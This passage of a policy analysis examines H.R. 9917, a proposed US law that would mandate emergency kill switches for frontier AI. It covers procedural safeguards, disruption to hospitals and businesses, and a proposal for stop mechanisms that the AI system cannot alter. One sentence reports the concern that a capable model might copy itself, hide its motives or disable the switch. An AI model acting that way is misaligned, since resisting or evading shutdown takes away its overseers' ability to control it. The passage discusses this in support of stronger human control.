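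The bill includes more safeguards than officials followed when they stopped two models, as its supporters can fairly point out. But it wouldn't prevent officials from stopping models that way again, because it leaves the government's export powers as they are. Congress could limit abuse further by narrowing the definition of loss of control and making the new procedure the only way to order an emergency shutdown.

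### Users who depend on the system

A shutdown also affects people who have done nothing wrong. An article published by NEPIC, an industry group in northeast England, complains that the June order cut off British users without warning. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the same worry about businesses that rely on a model covered by the bill.

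H.R. 9917 partly addresses this. When writing the rules, the department would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to move operations to a backup or an earlier version of the system. The section on emergency orders requires the action to be proportionate to the incident but doesn't mention the harm that the shutdown itself might do.

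Perez would give hospitals, banks and utilities a legal duty to keep a minimum service going without the AI, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorizing payments. This would cost money even if no shutdown happened, but it would make a shutdown easier to order, because officials may hesitate to stop a model that a hospital can't function without.

### What a stronger requirement could contain

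DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that the bill would still rely on companies' cooperation. Semafor adds that a capable model might copy itself, hide its motives or disable the switch. Fines may get an unwilling company to cooperate, but they can't restore a switch that the model has disabled.

Perez proposes that the parts that authenticate a stop command, check the sender's authority and carry out the command should all work independently of the agent. Lawmakers could turn this proposal into a short requirement that a company have at least one way to stop its system that uses nothing the system can change, and test it at set intervals with an inspector present. The requirement wouldn't have to specify a technology. A small firm might meet it with a management controller on a separate network, and a large one with staff who can open the right breakers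 by hand.
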